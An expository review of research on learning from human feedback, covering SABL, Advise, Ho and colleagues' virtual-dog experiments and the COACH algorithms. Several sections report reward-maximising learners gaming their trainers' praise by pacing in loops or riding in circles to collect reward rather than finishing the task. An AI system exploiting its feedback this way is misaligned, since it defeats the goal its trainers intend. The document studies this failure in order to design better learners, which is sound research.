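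The second study is a better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL, which differ mainly in how they treat silence. I-SABL learned the full task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to do so. The two did not differ significantly in the steps needed to get half or three quarters of the positions right, as one would expect if I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to learn what silence means. Most of these trainers had experience with dogs and used reward-focused feedback, which gave I-SABL plenty of silence to interpret. The benefit would probably be smaller with the paid workers, who rarely stayed silent.

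Loftin and colleagues measured the savings more exactly with simulated trainers, who taught a learner to reach one of 48 possible goals on a 15 × 15 grid while avoiding certain obstacles. The table shows the average number of steps and explicit signals each learner needed to identify the task.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABL, expecting a balanced trainer | 46.7 steps, 40.5 signals | 152.8 steps, 71.4 signals | 190.9 steps, 37.4 signals |
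| SABL, expecting the right kind of trainer | 46.7 steps, 40.5 signals | 65.0 steps, 50.8 signals | 51.3 steps, 11.1 signals |
| I-SABL | 44.4 steps, 39.1 signals | 68.7 steps, 54.1 signals | 76.2 steps, 14.8 signals |

Compared with a learner that ignored silence, I-SABL needed 55% fewer steps and 24% fewer feedback signals with a reward-focused trainer, and about 60% fewer of both with a punishment-focused one. The punishment-focused trainer needed to give very little feedback, because a learner that is mostly right receives mostly silence, which it can treat as confirmation. These trainers matched the algorithm's model exactly, so the figures show what the method can gain when its assumptions hold.

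A learner that treats feedback as reward could give silence a positive or negative value to suit the trainer, an option Loftin and colleagues considered but did not test. Suppose silence counts as +0.5 for a trainer who only punishes. If a good action receives +1 once and then a long run of silences, its average falls towards 0.5, and a bad action that received a single mistaken +1 can end up with a higher average. In SABL, each silence instead raises the probability that the good action is correct.

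### What a label leaves out

In Pac-Man, a move that wastes a turn and a move into the ghost both deserve the label "wrong", although the first only loses a point and the second loses the game. Advise can learn the difference from the game's score, but SABL had no coded reward to learn from. A NeurIPS reviewer argued that the surplus $d$ is a kind of value, so Advise still converted feedback into numbers. The authors answered that $d$ is used to estimate how likely an action is to be best and never mixes with the values inside the reinforcement learner. That seems right, and it means that a large $d$ cannot show that an action is important. For example, a trivial preference that the trainer has confirmed ten times has a larger surplus than a life-saving move she has approved once.

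Trainers might try to express importance by pressing harder or more often. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a learner could read a stronger signal as greater certainty, since few people make the same mistake five times in a row. They chose not to interpret it this way, because extra presses may also come from frustration or from the trainer's overall opinion of the learner.

Like a reward at $\gamma = 0$, a label also contains no information about the goal. In its basic form, Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state, so praise for stepping right in cell 2 teaches it nothing about cells 1 and 3. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that can generalise to states the trainer has never judged. In simulations it matched or outperformed the alternatives on average, but it still learns only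 which actions are good, not what goal they serve.

SABL's grid experiment reintroduced the goal by having the learner assume that the trainer was teaching the best route for one of 48 goals and one of four combinations of obstacles, which gave 192 candidate policies. Each signal counted as evidence for or against whole policies. In the corridor, a learner that knew the goal was at one end or the other could infer the whole route from one "right" in cell 2. But somebody has to list the possible goals beforehand, and the learner needs a map good enough to compute the best route to each. Loftin and colleagues left tasks without such a list to future work.

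The main weakness of this approach is its dependence on a model of the trainer. When SABL assumed a punishment-focused trainer but got a reward-focused one, it interpreted silence as approval when the trainer meant disapproval. The reverse mismatch caused the opposite error, and in both cases SABL failed to learn the task in most runs. Assuming a balanced trainer only slowed its learning. Advise also treats each label as independent evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. At $C = 0.8$, ten repetitions of the same mistake would give odds of more than a million to one in favour of a bad action.

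Another NeurIPS reviewer asked about shaping, in which an animal trainer is deliberately inconsistent and stops rewarding each stage once the animal has mastered it. The trainer's early "right" labels were sincere, but by the end they indicate the wrong behaviour. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels would guide the learner's exploration, and that the learner would pick up the proper behaviour from the coded reward once the trainer stopped giving feedback. That answer doesn't apply to a learner whose only reward is the trainer's approval.

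The people who trained Loftin and colleagues' dog sometimes changed their standards too. In about 85% of sessions in the first study, the trainer kept to one strategy throughout, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced feedback. One trainer rewarded every correct response at first and ignored mistakes, then rewarded only some correct responses, chosen at random, as the dog improved. This trainer's silence at first meant the dog was wrong, but later it often followed a correct choice. I-SABL fits one pair of silence rates to the whole session, so it is likely to misread part of a session like this.

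## The virtual dog experiments on how people teach

Advise and SABL both assume that trainers use praise and blame to label actions as right or wrong. This assumption can help a learner even if trainers mean something else by their feedback, so the success of these algorithms does not show how people teach. Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Joseph Austerweil studied how people teach by having them train a virtual dog. They published the first results in 2015 and the full series in 2019. Their Bayesian learner follows the approach that Loftin and colleagues, including Littman, had taken in SABL.

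### A garden with a loop in it

The dog has to walk home along a path and keep out of the garden. The map has nine tiles:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

The target policy is to go up, up, right and right. Ho and colleagues asked which of two model learners could acquire this policy from the feedback people give. The reward-maximising learner adds the feedback up, while the action-signalling learner infers the target policy from it. Both are models of the pupil, not of the people teaching it. The idea is that people's feedback should suit the kind of pupil they expect to be teaching.

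Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for every right step and −0.5 for every wrong one. The dog goes up, up and right, earning +0.5 each time. It then takes two steps down through the garden, for −0.5 each, and leaves the garden to the left, which earns +0.5 and puts it back at the start. The lap totals +1. Without discounting, the dog earns 2 by walking straight home and 3 by walking a lap first. The action-signalling learner has no reason to walk the lap, because it doesn't try to maximize total reward.

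Ho and colleagues give an exact condition for when such a loop matters. The learner must return to its starting tile and depart from the target policy at least once, and the route as a whole must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\,\big[R(s_t,a_t) + F(s_t,a_t)\big] > V^{\pi^*}(s_0)$$

Here $F$ is the trainer's feedback, $R$ is any reward the learner gets from elsewhere, and $H$ is the number of steps it plans ahead. The right-hand side is what the learner would earn by following the target policy. If such a route exists, the target policy is not the best one from that tile, so a learner that always learns the best policy cannot learn the target policy. A total above zero isn't enough, because the route must also earn more than walking straight home.

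A trainer who uses feedback as an incentive should try to avoid such loops, but one who uses it to communicate has no reason to, so loops in people's feedback would count against the idea that they teach by incentive. A lack of loops would be less informative, because a trainer who is communicating might happen not to create any.

### Judging one step at a time

In the first experiment, 39 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each judged 24 moves, one for every possible step on the map. A dog of a different colour made each move, so no dog had a history of earlier moves. The workers responded with a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through "Bad dog", doing nothing and "Good dog!" to a few treats (+1). According to the instructions, the scale was balanced around its midpoint.

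Afterwards the trainers answered questions about what the dogs would prefer. Thirty-five of the 39 thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. For one shock and one biscuit, 16 thought the dog would prefer them to nothing, 16 thought it would prefer nothing, and seven expected it not to care. Ho and colleagues could therefore judge each loop by the trainer's own view of what dogs like, without assuming that a biscuit exactly makes up for a shock.

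Ho and colleagues checked five loops. Three were back-and-forth moves between neighbouring path tiles, which counted if the person rewarded both steps. The other two ran through the garden and counted if the person had said that dogs would welcome that mixture of feedback. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one of the five. Feedback around the six-step loop totalled +1.20 on average. When a reward-maximising learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ was given each person's numerical feedback, it returned to a tile it had already visited in 38 of 39 cases.

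The responses averaged almost exactly zero, so a general surplus of praise can't explain this. Sophie's and TAMER's trainers had given more praise than blame, but they were watching a live learner, while here everyone judged every possible move once, including all the bad ones. Loops can evidently arise even when praise and punishment balance overall, as long as enough of the praise falls on steps the dog can repeat.

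The slider mixed shocks and treats, which are standard reinforcers, with scolding and praise, which are things people say. The trainers might have used one kind as an incentive and the other as a message, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and the other half used a scale of harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise. Thirty-six of 40 people created a loop with the physical scale, and 35 of 40 did with the verbal one. Groups of 40 are too small to rule out a modest difference, but using physical rewards and punishments clearly did not make people design incentives carefully.

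The individual patterns fit the communication view less well than the totals do. A cluster analysis, which groups people by how similar their responses are, found 15 people who rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, the pattern the action-signalling learner is designed for. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. Ho and colleagues call this "state training", and neither of their two hypotheses had predicted it. The remaining eight people fell into smaller groups. The 2015 analysis of the same responses, which measured similarity differently, put 17 people in each of the two large groups. Ho and colleagues noted only one person there who taught in the way required to train a reward-maximising learner.

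Most of the state trainers had understood the task, because 11 of the 16 had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or counting on the dog to see that all path tiles are alike. But their feedback would cause problems for both learners. On the middle tile of the left-hand column, a state trainer praises both the step up and the step down. If the praise is equally strong, the action-signalling learner can rule out the garden but has no evidence about which way the house is.

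### A dog that gets better

People might create loops at first and remove them once the dog knows the way. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "game days". The dog followed a script whatever they did. It moved at random for two days, improved over the next three, walked straight home on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step lap on day 8. Everyone rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive, so it seems nobody noticed the deception.

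The lap still had a positive total on day 8, averaging +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it more reward than punishment. Praise for correct steps along the path had fallen by only about 0.03 a day. People had noticed the dog's progress, since their daily ratings of its ability closely matched the script, but they kept praising steps it had already mastered.

Two perfect days might have been too few, so another 41 people trained a dog that walked straight home for seven days in a row. The average total feedback for its loop on day 12 was no longer clearly positive, at +0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Praise for steps along the path had dropped to around 0.43, roughly the level of a "Good dog!".

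This is the weakest result for the communication view. Ho and colleagues had pointed out that the first experiment would count for less if people's feedback turned into a workable set of incentives by the time the dog had learned. They answer that other loops may have survived, and that people who were trying to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative. Both points are fair, but a gradual decline in praise fits both a trainer phasing out incentives and a teacher who has less and less left to say. The basic action-signalling model doesn't predict the decline, because a correct step is equally correct on day 5 and day 12.

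### Training real algorithms

For the third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripted dog, which couldn't take advantage of trainers' mistakes, with working learning algorithms. Each of the three studies compared six learners and had 180 trainers, 30 per learner. Training lasted ten game days of at most ten steps each. People now chose among five buttons instead of using a slider.

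Four of the learners maximised reward. Two learned by trial and error, as Sophie did, and two planned ahead with a map, as the frog trained with VI-TAMER did. In each pair, one learner started with neutral value estimates, and the other started with high estimates for anything it had not yet tried, which led it to explore more.

The other two learners were action-signalling and started with different prior probabilities for the policies. The first gave equal probability to all $2^3 \times 3^4 \times 4 = 2{,}592$ possible policies, since three tiles on the map allow two moves, four allow three and the centre allows four. The second was limited to the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1.

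To check that all six learners could be taught in ten days, Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trainers of each of two types with every learner. An incentive-style trainer, which punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path and gave a large reward for reaching the house, successfully taught all six. A signalling trainer, which also praised each correct step, mainly succeeded with the action-signalling learners. So if people failed to teach the maximisers, the cause would be their feedback, not the algorithms or the time allowed.

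The incentive-style trainer succeeds with the action-signalling learners because punishments let them rule out wrong moves. A reward for the last step alone tells these learners nothing about the earlier ones. On the middle tile of the left-hand column, for example, the dog can go up, down or right, and once it has learned from punishment that down and right are wrong, up is the only option left.

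People were about equally good at teaching all six learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on to enter the house. The maximisers tended to walk back and forth along the path, collecting praise. Ho and colleagues counted a day as successful if the dog got home in fewer than seven steps. By this measure, people did better with the action-signalling learners in all three studies. In the first study, the dogs made a random move 20% of the time, which might have hidden what they had learned. The second study removed the random moves and found the same pattern. So did the third, which replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old who likes mud and has to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor and avoid the white carpet.

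In all three studies, people had less success with the maximisers that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error, although in Alex's case the planners caught up somewhat over the ten days. In the two dog studies, optimistic maximisers also did worse than neutral ones. Planning and exploration help a learner find the most rewarding behaviour, which here was a loop. The neutral trial-and-error learners got home more often because they settled for the first good route they found. Knox and Stone had suspected the same of their frog with limited planning.

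Of the two action-signalling learners, the one that considered all 2,592 policies was easier to teach overall in both dog studies. The other started with the assumption that path tiles might be rewarding in themselves, which its trainers had to correct. Both eventually learned the task, so the wrong assumption only made training take longer.

Trainers kept praising the steps that a maximiser was exploiting, although they could see it pacing up and down the path. Praise for correct steps along the path fell slightly over the ten days in every study, but no faster for maximisers than for action-signalling learners. In the first study, maximisers with a map received slightly more of this praise than those without one. In the second study, trainers of maximisers gave more praise for steps close to the house.

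Knox and Stone's frog trainers had adapted more, shifting towards punishment when their frog was far-sighted. The two findings are compatible, because Ho and colleagues compared praise for correct steps, and a trainer can also break a loop by punishing the steps back more severely. Some trainers may have tried this, but if so, they didn't punish enough, because most of the maximisers still failed to learn the task.

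### From loops to intentions

The experiments clearly show engineers that a learner that reads people's feedback as labels learns this task from them, while one that adds the feedback up over a long future usually does not. The title of the 2019 paper makes a psychological claim, that people teach with rewards and punishments "as communication, not reinforcements", which requires further inference from these results.

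A trainer can intend her praise as an incentive and still not foresee that the learner will loop to collect more of it. The programmers of the simulated bicycle meant their extra reward that way, and their learner rode in circles. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. A loop is therefore better evidence of how far ahead trainers think than of whether they mean their praise as an incentive.

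The third set of experiments partly answers this objection, because people saw the loops in action and still did not withdraw the praise. But they had at most a hundred steps to work out why the dog was pacing. To someone unfamiliar with positive reward cycles, a dog that turns round just before the house looks confused, and the natural response to a confused pupil is to repeat the lesson. Trainers might do this whether they meant their praise as a message, which they would be repeating, or as an incentive, which they would be strengthening because it did not seem to be working.

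People may also have expected a short-sighted dog. Someone can believe that a dog enjoys four praises more than it minds two scoldings, and still doubt that it would walk into the garden now to earn praise several steps later. The questions about dogs' tastes asked whether a dog would like the sequence, not whether it would plan for it. For a dog with $\gamma$ close to 0, praising each correct step is a good incentive. The experiments therefore rule out teaching aimed at a far-sighted maximiser, but are consistent with teaching aimed at a myopic one, such as TAMER.

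Trainers might also have assumed that dogs have wishes of their own. Feedback was the virtual learners' only reward, but real dogs get tired and want to go indoors. If a dog dislikes walking enough that each step has a reward of −0.2, six steps cancel the lap's average total of +1.20. Ho and colleagues left such rewards for future research, though their condition for a harmful loop includes them as $R$.

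These doubts also apply to Ho and colleagues' conclusions about everyday life. Children and dogs are good at getting rewards, so it is puzzling that people manage to train either if they give feedback that a reward maximiser can exploit. Ho and colleagues suggest that children and dogs probably read the feedback as communication. That may be so, but a tired or short-sighted pupil would ignore the reward cycles as well. Ho and colleagues themselves ask whether parents create such cycles and their children learn to exploit them, but nobody can find that out from a 3 × 3 map and paid online workers.

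Ho and colleagues don't claim that the two ways of teaching cover everything or exclude each other. If a shock were a purely arbitrary signal, a trainer could just as well use it to mean "right" and a biscuit to mean "wrong". Hardly anyone would, so the message seems to depend on the pupil liking biscuits and disliking shocks. The state trainers, about two fifths of the first group, are another reason for caution, because their signals were more about places than about actions. Still, the experiments give little support to the idea that ordinary trainers design their praise the way a programmer designs a reward function. Almost nobody taught that way, although simulated trainers who did could teach every learner.

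### Why it might pay to read praise as a message

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues offer a separate case for the communication view, based on what would work best rather than on what people do. They argue that evolution should have favoured learners who treat feedback from others differently from the rewards of nature. Unlike a bee sting, a parent's scolding expresses an opinion about what to do next, and the parent may know things that would take the child years to find out alone.

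Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object that his mother recognises as a butcher's knife. She scolds him for climbing onto the chair. If he learns only from consequences, he learns that climbing onto the chair leads to a scolding. He might also connect the scolding with the counter, but he has just as much reason to connect it with the refrigerator. If he takes the scolding as information about the value of what he was doing, he can consider what he was climbing up to do. The chair, the counter and the knife are parts of one plan, so one scolding can put him off all three.

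Teaching the same thing with incentives takes much more work, because the trainer also has to watch for loops and punish the steps that lead back to a rewarded step. Larger tasks need more of these corrections.

Ho and colleagues also describe a stronger effect, in which a child adopts the teacher's tastes. When a father says "Great job!" to an infant who tries avocado, she might learn that eating avocado earns praise, or she might come to enjoy avocado for its own sake. An ordinary reinforcement learner could learn only the first, because its reward function is fixed. Children do seem to keep habits that adults have rewarded. In one experiment the paper reviews, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. This is suggestive, but the rewarded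 children may have got used to the vegetable by eating more of it. Ho and colleagues call the evidence for these abilities circumstantial. Much of it comes from research on imitation, where even infants infer what someone is trying to do.

This version of the communication view may explain the state trainers. In it, feedback reports value, whereas in the action-signalling model feedback labels an action right or wrong. Suppose reaching the house is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. From the middle tile of the left-hand column, a step up leaves two more steps to the house and has a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while a step down leaves four and has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The step down is a mistake but still has positive value, so a trainer reporting value would praise both steps. Nobody has shown that the 16 people reasoned like this, and the pupil would have to work out the direction from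 small differences in the strength of the praise.

The evolutionary part of the argument concerns other animals, which learn very well from rewards and punishments. Biologists have found few good examples of species that use them to teach their young or to enforce cooperation, although they once expected to find many. Adult meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but this gives the pups a chance to learn rather than judging what they have done. Researchers watched for 12 weeks to see whether macaque mothers' "puckering" faces encouraged infants to walk to them, and found an effect in only one week. The closest case is the female cowbird, which responds to some of a male's songs with a stroke of her wing. He then sings those songs more often, but this happens only in courtship.

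Ho and colleagues argue that other animals rarely teach by reward because their pupils cannot work out what the teacher means by a reward. They admit that such teaching may be hard to detect in the wild. But human trainers use food to teach pigeons and dogs long routines, which shows that incentives can work on a pupil that doesn't understand the teacher's intentions, provided the teacher plans carefully. So the limits of animal teachers might explain the rarity of such teaching in nature as much as the limits of their pupils do.

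### Reading a punishment

The dog experiments could not separate a punishment's message from its harm, because a scolding or a shock delivered both at once. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) separated the two by asking people about punishments that do no harm but clearly communicate disapproval. People expected these to be as effective as harmful punishments, and in some situations consistently preferred them, although a harmless punishment should achieve little if punishment works as an incentive. In further experiments, participants looked for the message behind a punishment and expected the offender to learn more when the punisher's intention was easier to infer.

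This is more direct evidence than a loop, because it doesn't depend on whether people can foresee what a learner will do many steps later. But it is evidence about what people expect, and a punishment that everyone expects to work may still fail to change behaviour. People who will deal with each other again also have reasons to care about disapproval itself, so a harmless punishment between acquaintances can still be a sign of real harm later.

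Older studies suggest that people who give and receive feedback care about what it communicates. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they had been punished. They also cite studies in which learners who thought the teacher already knew their ability took praise badly, presumably because it implied low expectations, and took criticism as a compliment. A learner that simply added up praise would have no reason to respond this way. The action-signalling model cannot explain the response either, because it includes only whether the action was correct, not what the teacher believes about the learner.

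*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) extended the question to people who watch someone else being punished. Participants read about an authority in a hypothetical society. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, both before and after learning of the punishment, they rated how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish it was, whether it was biased against the person punished, and how wrong the act was. What they learned from the punishment depended on their initial beliefs, and a Bayesian model reproduced this pattern.

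Suppose a fair authority punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones, while a biased authority punishes 90% of both. Two observers think an act is equally likely to have been wrong or harmless. One is 90% sure that the authority is fair, and the other only 20% sure. When the authority punishes the act, the trusting observer becomes 83% confident that it was wrong, but the sceptic only 55%. The sceptic's belief that the authority is fair also falls, from 20% to 12%. Both observers have reasoned correctly from the same event, and Radkani and colleagues argue that this is why a punishment can teach some people a norm while the authority loses legitimacy with others.

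The action-signalling learner allows for a trainer who sometimes gives the wrong signal, but it assumes that every signal is about the action. It therefore cannot reach the sceptic's conclusion that the trainer is untrustworthy, and a biased or self-interested trainer can teach it the wrong policy.

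## COACH and feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

People who trained the virtual dog praised correct steps less as it improved, which the action-signalling model does not explain. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) proposed that trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does. Under this account, trainers praise improvement, so they have less to praise once the learner has improved. The paper calls feedback policy-dependent if the response to the same action in the same state can change with the learner's policy. TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that feedback does not depend on the learner's policy.

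A decline in praise over time is weak evidence that feedback depends on how well the learner is doing, and *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) attributes it to boredom or fatigue. MacGlashan and colleagues looked instead for a switch from praise to blame for the same action, which tiredness would not explain.

### The same walk after three histories

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each worker was told beforehand that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider like the one Ho and colleagues used, here scored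 from −50 to 50.

The dog followed a script for three walks. The last walk was always the alright one, and only the first two differed between groups. These were the responses to the first step of the last walk:

| Group | First two walks | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group differed significantly from each of the others. Most of its members rewarded a step that most people in the other groups punished, so feedback in this task depended on more than the state and action.

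The numbers fit the improvement explanation less well. If people's feedback had reflected only improvement, the steady group should have given feedback of about zero, since its dog did what it always did, and the degrading group should have been the harshest. Instead, the steady group was harsher than the degrading group on average, though not significantly. People may have thought the detour was wrong but made allowances for a dog that used to do worse. The steady group had also seen the dog ignore their feedback on the same detour twice, which might have made them punish it harder.

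### Why praise should fade

MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of the action under the learner's current policy. Suppose that in some state $Q(\text{right}) = 1$ and $Q(\text{left}) = 0$. If the learner picks right half the time, the state is worth 0.5, so right has an advantage of 0.5 and left has one of −0.5. Once it picks right 90% of the time, the state is worth 0.9, so the advantages become 0.1 and −0.9. A trainer who reports advantages will therefore praise correct actions less and criticize mistakes more as the learner improves.

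COACH treats feedback as an advantage, which matches what behaviour analysts teach animal trainers. They recommend reducing praise as a habit forms, responding more strongly to bigger changes, and rewarding a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punishing it later. For example, suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.6 and 1. The middle one has an advantage of about 0.6 for a learner that nearly always picks the worst, and about −0.4 for one that nearly always picks the best. Rewarding an action early and punishing it later is the shaping procedure that a reviewer had raised as a problem for Advise.

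Exact advantages would also prevent positive reward cycles, because the advantage averages zero over the actions a learner takes in a state. In the example, 90% of actions receive 0.1 and 10% receive −0.9. A learner that paced up and down the corridor by habit would therefore receive no net reward. But real trainers kept praising virtual dogs that did this. A trainer who underestimates a fast learner would give some extra praise, but that can hardly explain praise for a dog that keeps turning back.

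### A person in place of the critic

The algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), adapts a standard design with two parts. An actor chooses actions according to a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a critic estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected. COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback, $f$, instead:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

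The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and the absence of feedback leaves the parameters unchanged.

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback is on average

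$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. With $v = V^{\pi}$, the feedback is the advantage, but the trainer could also report $Q^{\pi}$ itself. The term $v$ drops out because raising the probability of one action lowers the others by the same total. In the state above, with the learner choosing evenly, a trainer who gives 1.5 for right and 0.5 for left teaches the same thing on average as one who gives 0.5 and −0.5. COACH can therefore tolerate surplus praise, as long as every action in a state gets the same surplus.

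This weakens the link between the crowd-worker study and the algorithm. The study showed that feedback for the same action depends on what the learner did before. In the model, that dependence comes mainly from changes in $V^{\pi}$, the term that drops out. Convergence depends on whether the difference between a trainer's responses to two actions matches the difference between the actions' values, which the study did not measure.

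The condition is also hard to meet. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, and in practice can only estimate it by watching. $Q^{\pi}$ also takes into account the learner's future mistakes. Suppose a learner in the corridor always turns back at cell 3, and only reaching the goal is rewarded. Neither step from cell 2 leads to the goal under this policy, so stepping right has no advantage over stepping left, but most trainers would probably praise the step to the right anyway.

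### Delay, traces and a discount factor in disguise

People give feedback roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so the version of COACH for live training applies each signal to the action taken $d$ steps earlier. On a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues set $d$ to 6, or about 0.2 seconds.

Feedback may also concern a whole stretch of behaviour. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent gradients in which older ones count less:

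$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a signal affects only one action. On the robot, an action a second earlier still gets about a fifth of the credit at $\lambda = 0.95$, and an action a minute earlier gets more than four fifths at $\lambda = 0.9999$. COACH can keep several traces at once, and the trainer's choice of signal can determine which one it uses.

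Seen from the action's side, the trace does something familiar. Ignoring the delay, each action receives credit for

$$f_t + \lambda f_{t+1} + \lambda^2 f_{t+2} + \dots$$

which is a return with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. With a long trace, COACH maximises the sum of its trainer's feedback much as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. If the trainer in the corridor kept giving +1 and −0.5 whatever the learner's skill, a $\lambda$ above about 0.82 would make the detour between cells 2 and 3 worthwhile again.

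A long trace does no harm when the trainer's feedback equals the true advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) for E-COACH, a variant with $\lambda = 1$ that also weights each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began. Later advantages average to zero, so they add noise to an action's credit but don't change it on average. The safety of a long trace in COACH therefore depends on whether the trainer's praise really fades as the learner improves.

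Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH can learn the wrong policy from other kinds of feedback, because it has no discount factor for the task. In their example, going left earns about 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever the value of $\gamma$.

### Three learners, three kinds of feedback

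MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on an 8 × 5 grid, where the direct route to the goal ran through six cells the learner should avoid. A program supplied three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. Action feedback added +1 for each correct step. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. They ran each combination 99 times:

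| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly with no trace; learned with $\lambda = 0.9$, but more slowly than Q-learning |
| Action | Went in circles to avoid finishing | Did best | Did nearly as well as TAMER |
| Improvement | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

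Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH handled the other kinds best, but it needed different settings for different kinds. Without an eligibility trace, COACH learns only from immediate feedback, as TAMER does. This keeps it from getting stuck in loops under action feedback, but it also prevents it from learning a route from a reward at the end. The program that simulated the trainer also computed the advantages from the learner's actual policy, which no human trainer can see.

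Shah and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 10 × 10 grid, but found that Q-learning did well with all three of their kinds of feedback, including a label of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Their proof that such labels are safe to maximise explains part of the difference. It assumes that a learner following the target policy gets 1 at every step for ever, so it applies to tasks that never end, like Knox and Stone's continuing maze. The corridor task ends at the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a learner in cell 3 gets 1 for finishing at once, but 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for stepping back first. If a far-sighted learner adds up the labels, they can therefore create loops too.

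### Training a robot in under two minutes

One of COACH's developers tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller whose buttons sent feedback of −1, +1 and +4. The −1 and +1 buttons used the shorter trace, and +4 used the one that reached back for minutes. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball, and the other two combined simpler parts. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

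TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two combined ones, and it tended to forget earlier training. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to TAMER treating each signal as an example of the correct score. Suppose rapid presses have raised TAMER's estimate for staying still near the ball to 10, and its estimate for driving forward near the cylinder is 5. When both objects are in view, the robot stays still, and the trainer presses +1 once. TAMER lowers its estimate for staying still towards 1, and if the estimate drops below 5, the robot drives off. In their test, a reward did make the robot abandon the rewarded behaviour. In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action.

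The unlearning comes from a real fault in treating a weak "good" as a low score, and an ordinary trainer could cause it. The rest of the comparison is less informative because the trainer knew how COACH worked, deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, and had a button for rewarding a long history of actions, which TAMER cannot use.

### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Their learner moved around a room in Minecraft. They first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images of the room, so human feedback only had to train a small part on top of it. Their method, Deep COACH, also stores stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with feedback from the trainer, and learns from them repeatedly.

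With these images, the original COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change its behaviour. Deep COACH adds a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so a few signals can change which action is most probable. The theory calls for drawing actions at random from these probabilities, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable one because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge.

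Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the room clockwise, each in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed more feedback before its behaviour changed. On patrol, Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned, whereas Deep COACH usually recovered. These results come from five runs of one task and three of the other, and the trainers were experts, two of the paper's own authors.

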